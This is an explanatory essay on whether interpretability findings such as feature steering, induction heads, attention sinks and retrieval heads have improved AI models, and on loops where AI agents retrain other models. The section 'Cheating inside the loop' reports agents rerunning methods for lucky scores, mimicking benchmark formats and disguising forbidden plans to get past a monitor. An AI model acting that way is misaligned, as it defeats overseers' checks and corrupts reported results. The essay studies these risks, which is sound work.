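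Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage", which fairly summarizes this evidence. The evidence suggests that steering seldom makes a model more capable, and that a ban aimed at capability gains would lose little effectiveness by allowing most steering. A prompt can also make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, and no rule on interpretability would cover prompts.

### Steering a model into reasoning

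There is at least one important exception. Reasoning models are language models with extra training to work through a problem step by step before answering, and they do much better at mathematics than their base models. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models to find out what the extra training teaches. Some of the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning and others by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions.

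The first step was to describe the models' reasoning. A sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features for each model sorted the sentences in that reasoning into groups. A language model then read examples from each group and named the group. The groups correspond to steps such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking from a dead end. For one of the models, 14 of the 15 names matched a label that a person had written.

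Next, they trained a direction for each group that would push the base model to take that kind of step. The base model then solved problems while the reasoning model ran beside it. Wherever the two agreed on the next token, the base model continued undisturbed. Where they disagreed, the autoencoder read the reasoning model's activations to decide which kind of step was due, and the matching direction steered the base model. The measure of success was the share of the reasoning model's advantage that steering recovered:

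share recovered = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning accuracy − base accuracy)

For the four models trained with reinforcement learning, the average was about 76% across three sets of mathematics problems. For the four distilled models it was 11%. The difference is clear in two reasoning models that share the same base, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reasoning model and test | Base | Steered | Reasoning | Share recovered |
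|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, GSM8K (school word problems) | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning, MATH500 (harder problems) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation, GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Distillation, MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

In the models trained with reinforcement learning, steering applied to only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. The choice of direction also mattered. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced the trained directions with random ones of the same size, the two base models they tested did worse than with no steering. When they kept the trained directions but chose among them at random, the share recovered fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

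They conclude that base models can already take most of the steps, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to take each one. Distillation seems to teach new steps as well, although the figure could instead be low because the method failed to find the right directions. The autoencoders' categories lean towards mathematics, so the conclusion may not hold for other kinds of reasoning.

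Taken literally, this is steering that makes a model much more capable. But the reasoning model has to exist already and run alongside, so the combination takes more compute than the reasoning model alone, and it usually does worse. The study's findings about training are more valuable. Venhoff and colleagues hope these will help people develop reasoning models more efficiently, and other work has moved towards lasting changes to models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which very small sets of added weights brought out reasoning in base models. According to Venhoff and colleagues, one such project recovered 73% to 90% of a reasoning model's performance.

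This study is hard to place on either side of the division. Its question was descriptive and a language model did the labelling, so it is a good example of automated interpretability. But the only convincing evidence that the description was right came from steering a base model so that it solved more problems. If a rule exempted the labelling but forbade the steering, there would be no convincing evidence that the labels were correct. Exempting the steering as an experiment would allow AI systems to search for interventions that raise mathematics scores, as long as the purpose was to explain something.

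### Misuse and faster progress

A rule that separates describing a model from changing it might aim to prevent misuse, in which somebody makes an existing model do harmful things, or faster capability progress, in which a finding helps a laboratory build stronger or cheaper models sooner. The improvement ban is about progress, but the rule fits misuse better, because a person who wants to misuse a model through its internals has to change something in it.

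Knowledge that helps researchers understand a model can also help people weaken its safety training. Researchers mostly agree that such risks exist, but disagree more about how much interpretability adds to them. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that directly manipulating open models could bring out dangerous capabilities, but consider the risk their method adds insignificant compared with that of ordinary fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can already do. Wu and colleagues mention bias and manipulated information as possible misuses of finer control over models, but see the immediate risks of their work as minimal. Goodfire was more cautious and withheld its harmful features, although its tool was for the general public and needed no technical skill.

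Distinguishing between describing a model and changing it is a poor way to limit capability progress. Ablation makes models worse, most steering does some damage, and persona vectors leave general ability roughly unchanged, yet all three would lose the exemption if used outside an experiment. The conclusion that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has would keep the exemption because it only describes a model, but a laboratory could use it to plan its next training run.

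The two harms also call for different precautions. A regulator worried about misuse can ask researchers to keep certain directions private, as Goodfire did, and can concentrate on models whose weights are public. Secrecy does much less to slow AI progress, because the laboratory that made a finding can still apply it to its own next model.

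## Have interpretability findings improved architectures or made models cheaper?

A laboratory can apply what it learns about one model to the next, but there are few public examples of this. Nearly all the clearest cases concern attention, the mechanism that carries information between words in a language model, and humans did the interpretability work in all of them. Most of the changes also drew on older engineering ideas, so it matters whether engineers needed the interpretability finding, as well as how much they gained.

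### Induction heads and H3

Critics of interpretability research usually begin with H3, an architecture from 2022 that was meant to replace most of a model's attention layers. Attention is expensive on long texts because it compares each token with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and a text of 10,000 takes about 50 million. A state space model is cheaper because it reads the tokens in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size:

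xᵢ = A·xᵢ₋₁ + B·uᵢ

yᵢ = C·xᵢ + D·uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the current token, xᵢ is the summary after reading it, yᵢ is the output, and A, B, C and D are weights. In 2022 these models did well on audio and other long signals but lagged behind attention on language.

The interpretability finding came from Anthropic, whose researchers had described induction heads earlier that year. These are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a story mentions "Livia Maro" and "Livia" appears again later, an induction head finds the first "Livia" and raises the score of the token that followed it, "Maro". The heads form abruptly early in training, at about the time that models become much better at learning from examples in their prompts. The researchers argued that induction heads account for most of that ability.

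In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small artificial tasks to test whether state space models could do the same. In the induction head task, the model reads a string of symbols that includes a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model must output the symbol that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by "a", and must answer "2". The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models in per cent. S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS) are earlier state space models.

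| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

A blog post by Hazy Research (2023), the Stanford group behind H3, reports much lower associative recall scores for the older models (20.1 and 27.1), so the size of that gap depends on the set-up. H3 scores above 99 in both accounts.

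Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens across the text. They designed H3 to have both:

output = Q × SSM₂( SSM₁(K) × V )

Q, K and V are three weighted versions of the input, and SSM₁ and SSM₂ are two state space models. SSM₁ shifts its memory one place at each step, turning [a, b, c] into [0, a, b], so the previous token is available when the model reads the next. In the example, the memory holds "a" when the model reads "2". The first multiplication passes the "2" on because the token before it was "a". SSM₂ then stores the "2" for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, the multiplication by Q outputs the stored "2".

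Fu and colleagues then tested ordinary language, training models of about 125 million parameters on web text and measuring their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| GSS | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer (attention in every layer) | 20.6 |
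| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3, a layer inspired by induction heads, closed most of the gap with the Transformer, and a hybrid of H3 and two attention layers did better than the Transformer. So did a hybrid that used GSS instead of H3, although GSS wasn't inspired by induction heads and had failed the induction head task. The H3 hybrid was only 0.2 points better than the GSS hybrid.

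Fu and colleagues scaled the hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters, where it still had lower perplexity than Transformers of the same size and generated text 2.4 times faster. That speed comes from the fixed-size summary, which earlier state space models also had. Neither the faster generation nor a separate algorithm for fast training on graphics chips came from research on induction heads.

The interpretability finding helped Fu and colleagues choose the test that showed what was missing. They took the remedy, which was to add multiplications, from linear attention, an earlier variant of attention that needs less compute. Associative recall was also already a familiar task in machine learning, so somebody could have reached H3 without knowing about induction heads. But the finding gave a reason to think that such a small task mattered for language.

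### What became of H3

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, called the architecture a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. The post also pointed to Hyena, a successor to H3 whose developers credited research on the mechanisms of Transformers. Its author thought neither architecture was likely to become state of the art, but took the risks of publishing interpretability work more seriously afterwards. One commenter replied that no real advance in capabilities had come from such claims, and especially none that lasted as models grew.

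Work from the same Stanford group soon supported the sceptical commenter. Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang (2023), in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*, trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, including H3, Hyena and Transformers. The attention-free models still had higher perplexity than the Transformers, and more than 82% of the difference came from tokens that the model could have predicted by recalling earlier text. The researchers found these tokens by looking for pairs of words that occur twice, as in the "Livia Maro" example. On these tokens, a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than a Transformer with 70 million.

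This was odd, because H3 and Hyena had solved the artificial recall task. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the task was too easy. Each text contained only one question, always at the same position, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 symbols. Real language often requires several recalls at unpredictable positions. On a harder version with these properties, the attention-free models needed wider layers as the texts grew longer, while attention did not.

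This is because these models combine tokens by fixed shifts. A channel that reads from six places back does so for every token. If the answer for "a" is two places back and the answer for "c" is six, the model needs a separate channel for each distance. Longer texts contain more possible distances, so they require more channels. Attention selects positions based on the text's content, so it doesn't need the extra channels.

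To confirm the diagnosis, the researchers replaced three layers of an attention-free model with layers that used attention only where the current token had appeared before. This lowered perplexity from 11.01 to 9.54, closing about 94% of the gap to a full attention model (9.44). Using the same amount of attention at random positions worsened perplexity to 12.94. A version that learned where to use attention reached 9.59.

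This second diagnosis was more useful than the first. Eyuboglu and colleagues reached it by sorting a model's errors by type of token and working out by hand what weights the architecture would need, not by looking inside a trained model. Interpretability research had led to a good question, but ordinary error analysis and mathematics showed that the first answer was incomplete.

State space models were later used at scale. In December 2023, Albert Gu and H3's co-author Tri Dao published Mamba, which lets the summary depend on the content of the text, the property that Eyuboglu and colleagues had found necessary. Their tests of Mamba included an induction head task. *Mambalaya* (2026) cites several released models that descend from Mamba, including Codestral Mamba, Falcon Mamba, and the hybrids Jamba and Nemotron-H. *HydraHead* (2026) cites two newer hybrids, Nemotron 3 Super and Olmo Hybrid,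 and *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) cites a third generation of Mamba.

The commenter's claim that nothing persisted with scale now looks too strong, since companies have built large models on this line of work. But by now the architecture owes little to induction heads. Interpretability contributed a test that several teams used, while the architecture developed through signal processing, linear attention and a lot of trial and error. The popularity of hybrids also suggests that designers still find some attention worth the computation it requires.

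### Attention sinks

The discovery of attention sinks led more directly to a change. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A head therefore can't assign zero weight everywhere, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, many heads put the weight on the first few tokens, which every later token can attend to. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues at MIT and Meta named these tokens attention sinks in 2023.

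Suppose an attention head scores four earlier tokens 6, 0, 0 and 0. Softmax gives the first token a weight of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 3), or about 99%. If the head has learned to copy almost nothing from that token, it is effectively switched off. If the first token is then removed from memory, the other three each get a weight of a third, and the head adds a mixture of three irrelevant tokens to the model's calculations.

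This explained why models broke down once they discarded the first tokens of a long text. A model stores information about every token it processes, so one that runs for a long time, such as a chat assistant, eventually fills its store. The obvious fix is to keep only the most recent tokens. When Llama 2 13B kept its last 1,024 tokens, its perplexity on a long book was 5,158. When it kept the first four and the last 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

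The resulting method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens and a window of recent ones. It let models process more than four million tokens without breaking down and ran up to 22.2 times faster than an alternative that reprocessed the recent window for every new token. It needs no retraining, but it doesn't give a model a longer memory, because anything outside the window is still lost. The method depended on the finding more than H3 did, since nobody would have reason to keep four meaningless tokens without knowing what the model used them for.

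Engineers then asked whether a model could do without sinks altogether. In 2025, Zihan Qiu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, added a gate to the output of each attention head:

output = σ(w·x) × (attention output)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When its output is close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing, so it no longer has to direct its attention to a harmless token. The researchers compared more than 30 variants in models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters. The best placement of the gate lowered perplexity by up to 0.2 and raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by about two points. It also reduced the share of attention on the first token from almost half to about 5%. The gated models trained more stably and performed better when the researchers extended them to longer texts. Alibaba used the gate in Qwen3-Next, which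 it released in September 2025.

Gated attention is the strongest case for spillover, because a commercial developer built it into a new model and the model's general ability improved. But gates have been common in neural networks since the 1990s, and Qiu and colleagues found the best one by training and comparing many variants. They attributed the gain partly to the gate making each head's calculation more flexible, which is unrelated to attention sinks. The finding about sinks probably wasn't needed to discover the gate, but it helped to explain why the gate also improved performance on long texts, and it gave other developers a reason to adopt it.

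### Retrieval heads and long-context memory

StreamingLLM loses any text that leaves its window, so it handles questions about the first chapter of a long book poorly. A 2024 study by Wenhao Wu and colleagues suggested a way around this. They hid a sentence in a long text, asked models about it, and recorded which attention heads attended to the sentence while the models copied out the answer. Fewer than 5% of the heads did this consistently. Switching off these retrieval heads led the models to give made-up answers, while switching off the same number of random heads did much less damage.

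If only some heads look far back, only those heads need the full text in memory. DuoAttention, which Xiao and colleagues published later in 2024, gives retrieval heads the full store and every other head just the attention sinks and a recent window. To decide which heads are which, the researchers temporarily replaced each head's output with a mixture:

mixture = α · (output with full memory) + (1 − α) · (output with short memory)

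They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the α values, one per head, on an artificial task that required recalling a hidden passage. The training penalised large values, so α stayed high only for heads that needed the full memory.

DuoAttention cut the memory needed for long texts to as little as about 39% of the original in models where each attention head has its own store of keys and values, and to as little as about 60% in models whose heads share stores, as in most recent designs. Text generation was up to 2.18 times as fast in the first group and up to 1.50 times as fast in the second, and accuracy fell only slightly.

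The method depended on the idea that heads differ in this way, but it did not need the earlier list of retrieval heads, because training α produces its own list. People supplied the idea, and an ordinary optimisation procedure found the heads. No AI system had to explain what any head did. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* cites a 2026 method, LycheeDecode, that also treats heads differently to handle long texts faster. The subtitle of *HydraHead*, "From Head-Level Functional Heterogeneity to Specialized Attention Hybridization", describes a similar step from what heads do to how to design them.

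### Pruning, training data and reinforcement learning

An engineer could also use measurements from inside a model to decide what to delete, as in the hypothetical case of the idle components. In 2024, Andrey Gromov and colleagues took a similar approach, measuring how much each layer changes a model's activations. They found that many of the deeper layers change them very little. With a small amount of retraining, they could remove up to half of the layers in some models with little loss on question-answering tests.

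Those tests may miss abilities that the deleted layers support. In their survey of reasoning models, Hu and colleagues report that certain layers matter most for mathematics, and that these are largely fixed after the first stage of training. Interpretability could show engineers which layers to keep. Goodfire's sparsity result doesn't help with deletion, since the unneeded neurons differ from token to token. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) examines what ablation implies for compressing models that mix attention with state space layers.

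The same kind of measurement can help developers choose training data. LESS, which Mengzhou Xia and colleagues published in 2024, estimates how each example would change a model's weights and selects the examples whose changes resemble those from a target task. Training on the selected 5% often gave better results than training on the full dataset. The method uses a signal from inside the model but no concepts, labels or circuits. Like Gromov's layer measurements, it predicts results without explaining them, and developers can use it without knowing why it works.

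Research on models' internal signals has so far explained reinforcement learning more than it has improved it. During this training, a model must both try new approaches (exploration) and repeat those that already earn rewards (exploitation). Developers usually judge the balance by how varied the model's next words are, and training can fail when that variety collapses. A survey by Hu and colleagues describes a 2025 proposal to measure exploration and exploitation from the model's activations instead. By that measure they are separate processes, so a developer might be able to encourage both at once. The survey presents this as a new direction for refining the algorithms, not an established improvement.

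The survey also covers a circuit analysis comparing training methods. Training on worked solutions activates many new attention heads, while reinforcement learning activates far fewer and keeps adjusting which ones the model uses. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiments and suggests that worked solutions add skills and reinforcement learning organises them.

However, the best evidence for that recipe came from training models in different ways and testing them. Reinforcement learning taught models to solve new kinds of problem if they had first learned basic skills separately, but not if they had first learned from complete solutions. Similarly, researchers who analysed models' written reasoning found that a model seldom changes its answer when it reflects, but that training on examples with reflection makes its first attempt more accurate. A developer could use that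 result to choose training data, and the researchers found it without examining activations.

### AI interpreters have no such case yet

No published case from 2026 or earlier appears to show an AI interpreter's own finding leading to a more capable or cheaper model. The nearest is probably Venhoff and colleagues' steering study, in which a language model labelled the reasoning steps, but people designed the study and drew its conclusions about training. Developers can also use the reading of a feature as a reward during training, but people have chosen which features to reward.

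The absence of published examples is weak evidence that AI interpreters can't make such findings. Agents have only recently become good enough to run interpretability experiments, and a company that gained an advantage from a finding would have little reason to publish it. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment and may also withhold a useful finding about its architecture.

An AI agent could do some of the work behind these cases. Eyuboglu and colleagues spent weeks adjusting their recall task before it reproduced the failure they saw in real text. An agent could write many such tasks, train small models on each and keep the tasks that reproduced the failure. It would still need compute for the larger tests, as the Stanford group did for its 17 models. But an agent that investigated why an efficient architecture fails would be explaining one model and improving the next in the same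 project.

### Architecture changes that made neurons readable

Changes to architecture can also make models easier to interpret. Researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, a 2014 image model. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

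He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that they were broadly readable at every scale. In a small version, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a large version has separate neurons for particular kinds. Cammarata takes this as evidence against superposition, since the small versions didn't mix unrelated concepts. When he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were messy again. He attributes this to an ordinary failure to learn properly, which he considers easy to fix.

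*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* hinted at this in 2020, when it suggested that some messy units in the model's early layers were probably the result of a weak training signal. It noted that InceptionV1 was older than batch normalisation, which keeps activations in a steady range during training, and Adam, which adjusts the size of each weight's updates. Both make deep networks much easier to train. However, the article's remark was about the early layers, while Cammarata's result is about the last one.

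The result depends on Cammarata's judgement of what counts as readable, and Nanda's objection that his standard for a single meaning is too loose also applies here. It also comes from only one image model, a small one by current standards. Still, a change from almost none being readable to nearly all is too large for a slightly loose standard to explain, and the comparison holds the data and model size constant.

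Cammarata's result is compatible with an older experiment that seems to contradict it. Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* reported that image models' test accuracy rose by more than two percentage points when training discouraged neurons from responding to a single class of image, such as cats. Encouraging this selectivity quickly damaged the models. But Facebook AI measured only selectivity for a class, and a person can also understand a neuron that isn't selective for any class, such as one that detects V shapes in cats, cars and foxes. The experiment does show that forcing neurons to be readable by a crude measure can make a model worse, whereas in Cammarata's case readability was a side effect of better training.

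If he is right, interpretability has gained more from capabilities work in this model than it has contributed to it. But if messy neurons are a sign that a layer has learned badly, as his explanation implies, an engineer could compare two architectures by asking an AI system to label the neurons in each and counting how many it can explain. The labelling would change neither model, but the engineer would be using it to choose the better design.

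### Most improvements came from elsewhere

A sceptic can accept these cases and still think interpretability has contributed little. Another commenter on the H3 post listed the additions to neural networks that had lasted as models grew larger: attention, residual connections (which let information skip past a layer), better ways of encoding word order, and layer normalisation, which keeps activations in a steady range. None came from studying the internals of a trained language model. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about theory but accept that people still train networks with methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice.

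Interpretability researchers make similar admissions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list better training and cheaper inference (running a trained model) among the field's goals, but think the field is still far from reaching most of them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that most work on mechanisms "remains fundamentally descriptive". Such work explains what a finished model computes, but seldom why the computation developed or how to produce it on purpose.

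Biderman and colleagues also give a reason why so few findings carry over to new models. Most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single point in its training. When researchers have compared several, the general mechanisms were fairly stable, but the neurons that carried them out varied a good deal. A neuron label is therefore of little use in designing a different model. Engineers could build on induction heads, attention sinks and retrieval heads because these occur in many models. Automated interpretability has mostly produced descriptions of individual parts of individual models, such as neuron labels.

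This supports a lenient view of labelling, but it may not last. Biderman and colleagues want the field to predict how training will turn out, intervene while it is under way and eventually design it. They cite a study that found language models develop an internal representation of syntax suddenly. By changing when this happened, the researchers confirmed that it leads to a later improvement in grammar. If more of the field worked like this, it would become more useful for both safety and building models.

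According to a second comment on the H3 post, the average is an unreliable guide because so few advances of any kind still help as models grow. A short list of failures is therefore weak evidence about the next attempt, and a single success could have a large effect. Gated attention is a modest success by that standard, and a finding that halved the cost of training would matter more than all the cases below.

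| Case | Finding | Change | Measured result | Was the finding needed? | Who did the interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 (2022) | Induction heads recall and compare tokens | State space layer that can do both | Perplexity of 21.0, against 24.0 for GSS and 20.6 for a Transformer | Partly: it suggested the test tasks | People |
| StreamingLLM (2023) | Heads put spare attention on the first tokens | Keep four initial tokens in memory | Up to 22.2 times faster than reprocessing the window | Yes | People |
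| Gated attention (2025) | Heads need a way to contribute nothing | Gate on each head's output | Up to about two points on MMLU | Probably not, but it helped to explain the gain | People |
| DuoAttention (2024) | Few heads look far back | Full memory for those heads only | Up to 2.55 times less memory | The idea was, the earlier list of heads was not | People, with a numerical search |
| Layer pruning (2024) | Many deep layers change activations little | Delete up to half of the layers | Little loss on question answering | The measurement was, an explanation was not | People |
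| LESS (2024) | Some examples change the weights as the target task does | Train on 5% of the data | Often better than using all the data | The measurement was, an explanation was not | People |
| Activation signals in reinforcement learning (2025) | Exploration and exploitation are separate processes | Proposed new training signal | No established gain | Yes, for the proposal | People |
| InceptionV1 retrained (2026) | None: the influence ran the other way | Later architectural improvements | Readable last-layer neurons rose from almost none to 99–100% | Not applicable | Cammarata |

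## What happens when findings are fed back into training?

In the architecture cases, a person always stood between the finding and the better model. Somebody read about attention sinks, had an idea and built something with it. An AI system that feeds its own findings into training doesn't need that person, and the result is a closed loop. For the invented model that tells journalists the Colosseum is in Milan, the loop would have four steps:

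1. An AI system examines the target and diagnoses the fault.
2. It turns the diagnosis into a reward or into training data, such as conversations in which journalists get the right city.
3. A training run adjusts the target's weights.
4. The AI system examines the new version and decides what to try next.

It isn't obvious at which step AI improves AI, but the choice of data or reward is the better one to look at, because it determines what the target model learns. Examining the target doesn't change it, and the training run that does change its weights is carried out by ordinary optimisation software, not an AI system. If the AI system writes the training examples, it has designed the change, but if a person writes them after reading its diagnosis, it has only described a fault.

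The scoring is part of the improving too, because an agent that trains 150 versions uses the scores to choose which one to keep.

The improvement ban may or may not cover the repair. The repaired model gives more correct answers than before, so it has improved by any ordinary test of knowledge, but its developer would probably classify the work as safety research.

### Claude as an alignment researcher

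Chen, Wen and Kirchner give the most complete public example of the loop in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 report from Anthropic's Fellows Program. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 correct ten faults, one at a time, in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safety training) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output).

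Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results, trained the target for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip and received a score. The agents could see each other's results on a shared forum and leaderboard. A monitor, also Claude, read the code beforehand and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

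For each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 60 to 86 out of 100 gains 26 of the 40 points it lacked, so it closes 65% of the gap. A model that goes from 95 to 98.25 also closes 65% of the gap, but it gains only 3.25 points. So the percentage doesn't show how bad the model was at the start or how safe it is now.

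Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the shares from these with a geometric mean (multiply the n shares and take the nth root). Shares of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A single share of zero makes the whole score zero, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Results for all ten faults also improved on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Petri, the auditing agent, found less of the unwanted behaviour in almost every comparison.

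These results depended on having several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed it by only 2.0%, respectively.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for training methods from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the faults. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea, and Chen's team implemented and scored the proposed methods. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average.

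Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers never saw a score and so couldn't revise their ideas. Claude's result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it benefits from lucky measurements. Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where Claude closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals. Anthropic says Claude did 20% better than the best human proposal.

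A separate experiment better tests whether the agents needed human direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because within about 20 methods they had converged on similar approaches. People still chose the faults, the benchmarks and the rules, but choosing where the search began added little on these problems.

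Each agent also costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the study's human researchers. A laboratory can therefore afford many more attempts by agents, even if a person with the same feedback would do better on each one.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the main experiment, a strong model corrected much weaker ones. A model working on its successor matters more for a ban on AI improving AI. Chen and colleagues therefore gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on a combined index of many capability benchmarks (156 against 158).

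Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten faults at once. It could create training data but not new training methods, and Petri supplied the scores. The researchers rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the faults, made the model more likely to recognise tests or made it refuse more harmless requests. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after the full alignment training.

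Anthropic calls this solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison favors Sonnet 5 in two ways. Petri both selected the winning solution and scored it, so the 65% includes some luck and perhaps some fitting to the test. Production alignment training also covers more than the ten faults in this audit. Nobody has tested whether the improvement would last through the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a new model normally goes through.

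Even a much smaller saving would matter. Anthropic suggests that Claude might one day directly align its stronger successors, and here the AI system chose training data for a near-frontier model. If a developer used such a solution in a release, an AI system would be doing part of the work of building its next product, and that work would be labeled safety research.

### Cheating inside the loop

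An agent trying to raise its score may also cheat. After the main runs, Chen and colleagues had Claude scan all 1,601 transcripts for cheating, and it flagged 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method hoping to get a higher score by luck, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Some transcripts fell into more than one category.

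None of the 39 became a reported method. Only one reached the top three on a leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. But the 2.4% includes only the cases the monitor recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. Later models may not. Chen and colleagues also warn that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluations themselves.

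### Where the model's internals come in

This loop starts from benchmarks and behavioural audits, not from the model's internals. The researchers named each fault in advance, and the agents judged its severity from the target model's answers. The study therefore isn't an example of automated interpretability finding and repairing a fault.

Some of the repairs used the model's internals. About 24% of the 1,601 methods used activation steering, and on jailbreaks the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to the direction that makes a model refuse requests. Chen and colleagues also repeated the sycophancy search with different restrictions on what the agents could use, and the results suggest how much access to internals can add.

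| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers, public data only | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method, including steering | 26.4% |

In self-distillation, the target learns to match the word probabilities of a copy of itself that has an advantage, such as a prompt without a pushy user. In the unrestricted search, agents often first steered that copy away from the sycophantic direction to give the target a better example. The winning method did this. The experiment covered one fault with one run per row, and the last row also allowed other techniques, so steering can't be credited with the whole difference of 7.7 points. The steering ended when training did, but its effect stayed in the weights, as with persona vectors.

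### A probe as the reward

Goodfire's method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), depends directly on a model's internals. In *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues used it to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check answers easily, as in mathematics. Checking a long answer about history takes more work, because a person or a strong model has to look up each claim. Prasad and colleagues asked whether a probe on the model's own activations could do the checking.

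They first had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, label claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. They then trained four probes to imitate its judgements. One locates the claims in a text, and another estimates whether a claim is false. When that estimate is high enough, Gemma must decide whether to maintain the claim, retract it or correct it. The other two probes grade the retractions and corrections. For each attempt,

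reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original version of Gemma judges legibility and relevance. In an invented example, Gemma writes that the Colosseum is in Milan and then corrects this to Rome. If the correction scores 0.9 for legibility, 1 for relevance and 0.8 from the probe, the reward is 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, not on the student, which is the copy being trained. The student writes a correction, the frozen copy reads it, and the probes read the frozen copy's activations. If the probes ran on the student, training could raise the reward by changing how the student represents a false claim while leaving the claim in place. With a frozen copy, the student can raise its reward only by writing different text. It could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy, but the other two scores make this harder.

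Hallucinations fell by 58%, but only 10 of those points came from the trained model itself, which hallucinated less even with the probes switched off. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma writes it, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate, and the remaining 13 came from repairs to individual claims. Reaching 58% also requires making 32 attempts at each repair and using the probes to choose the best one. With the monitoring probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original Gemma already achieved a reduction of about 31%.

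RLFR is also only partly automated. People chose to reduce Gemma's hallucinations, designed the probes and ran the training, while Gemini supplied the labels. But the method supplies a missing part of the closed loop, because it turns a reading from inside a model into a training signal without a person judging each answer.
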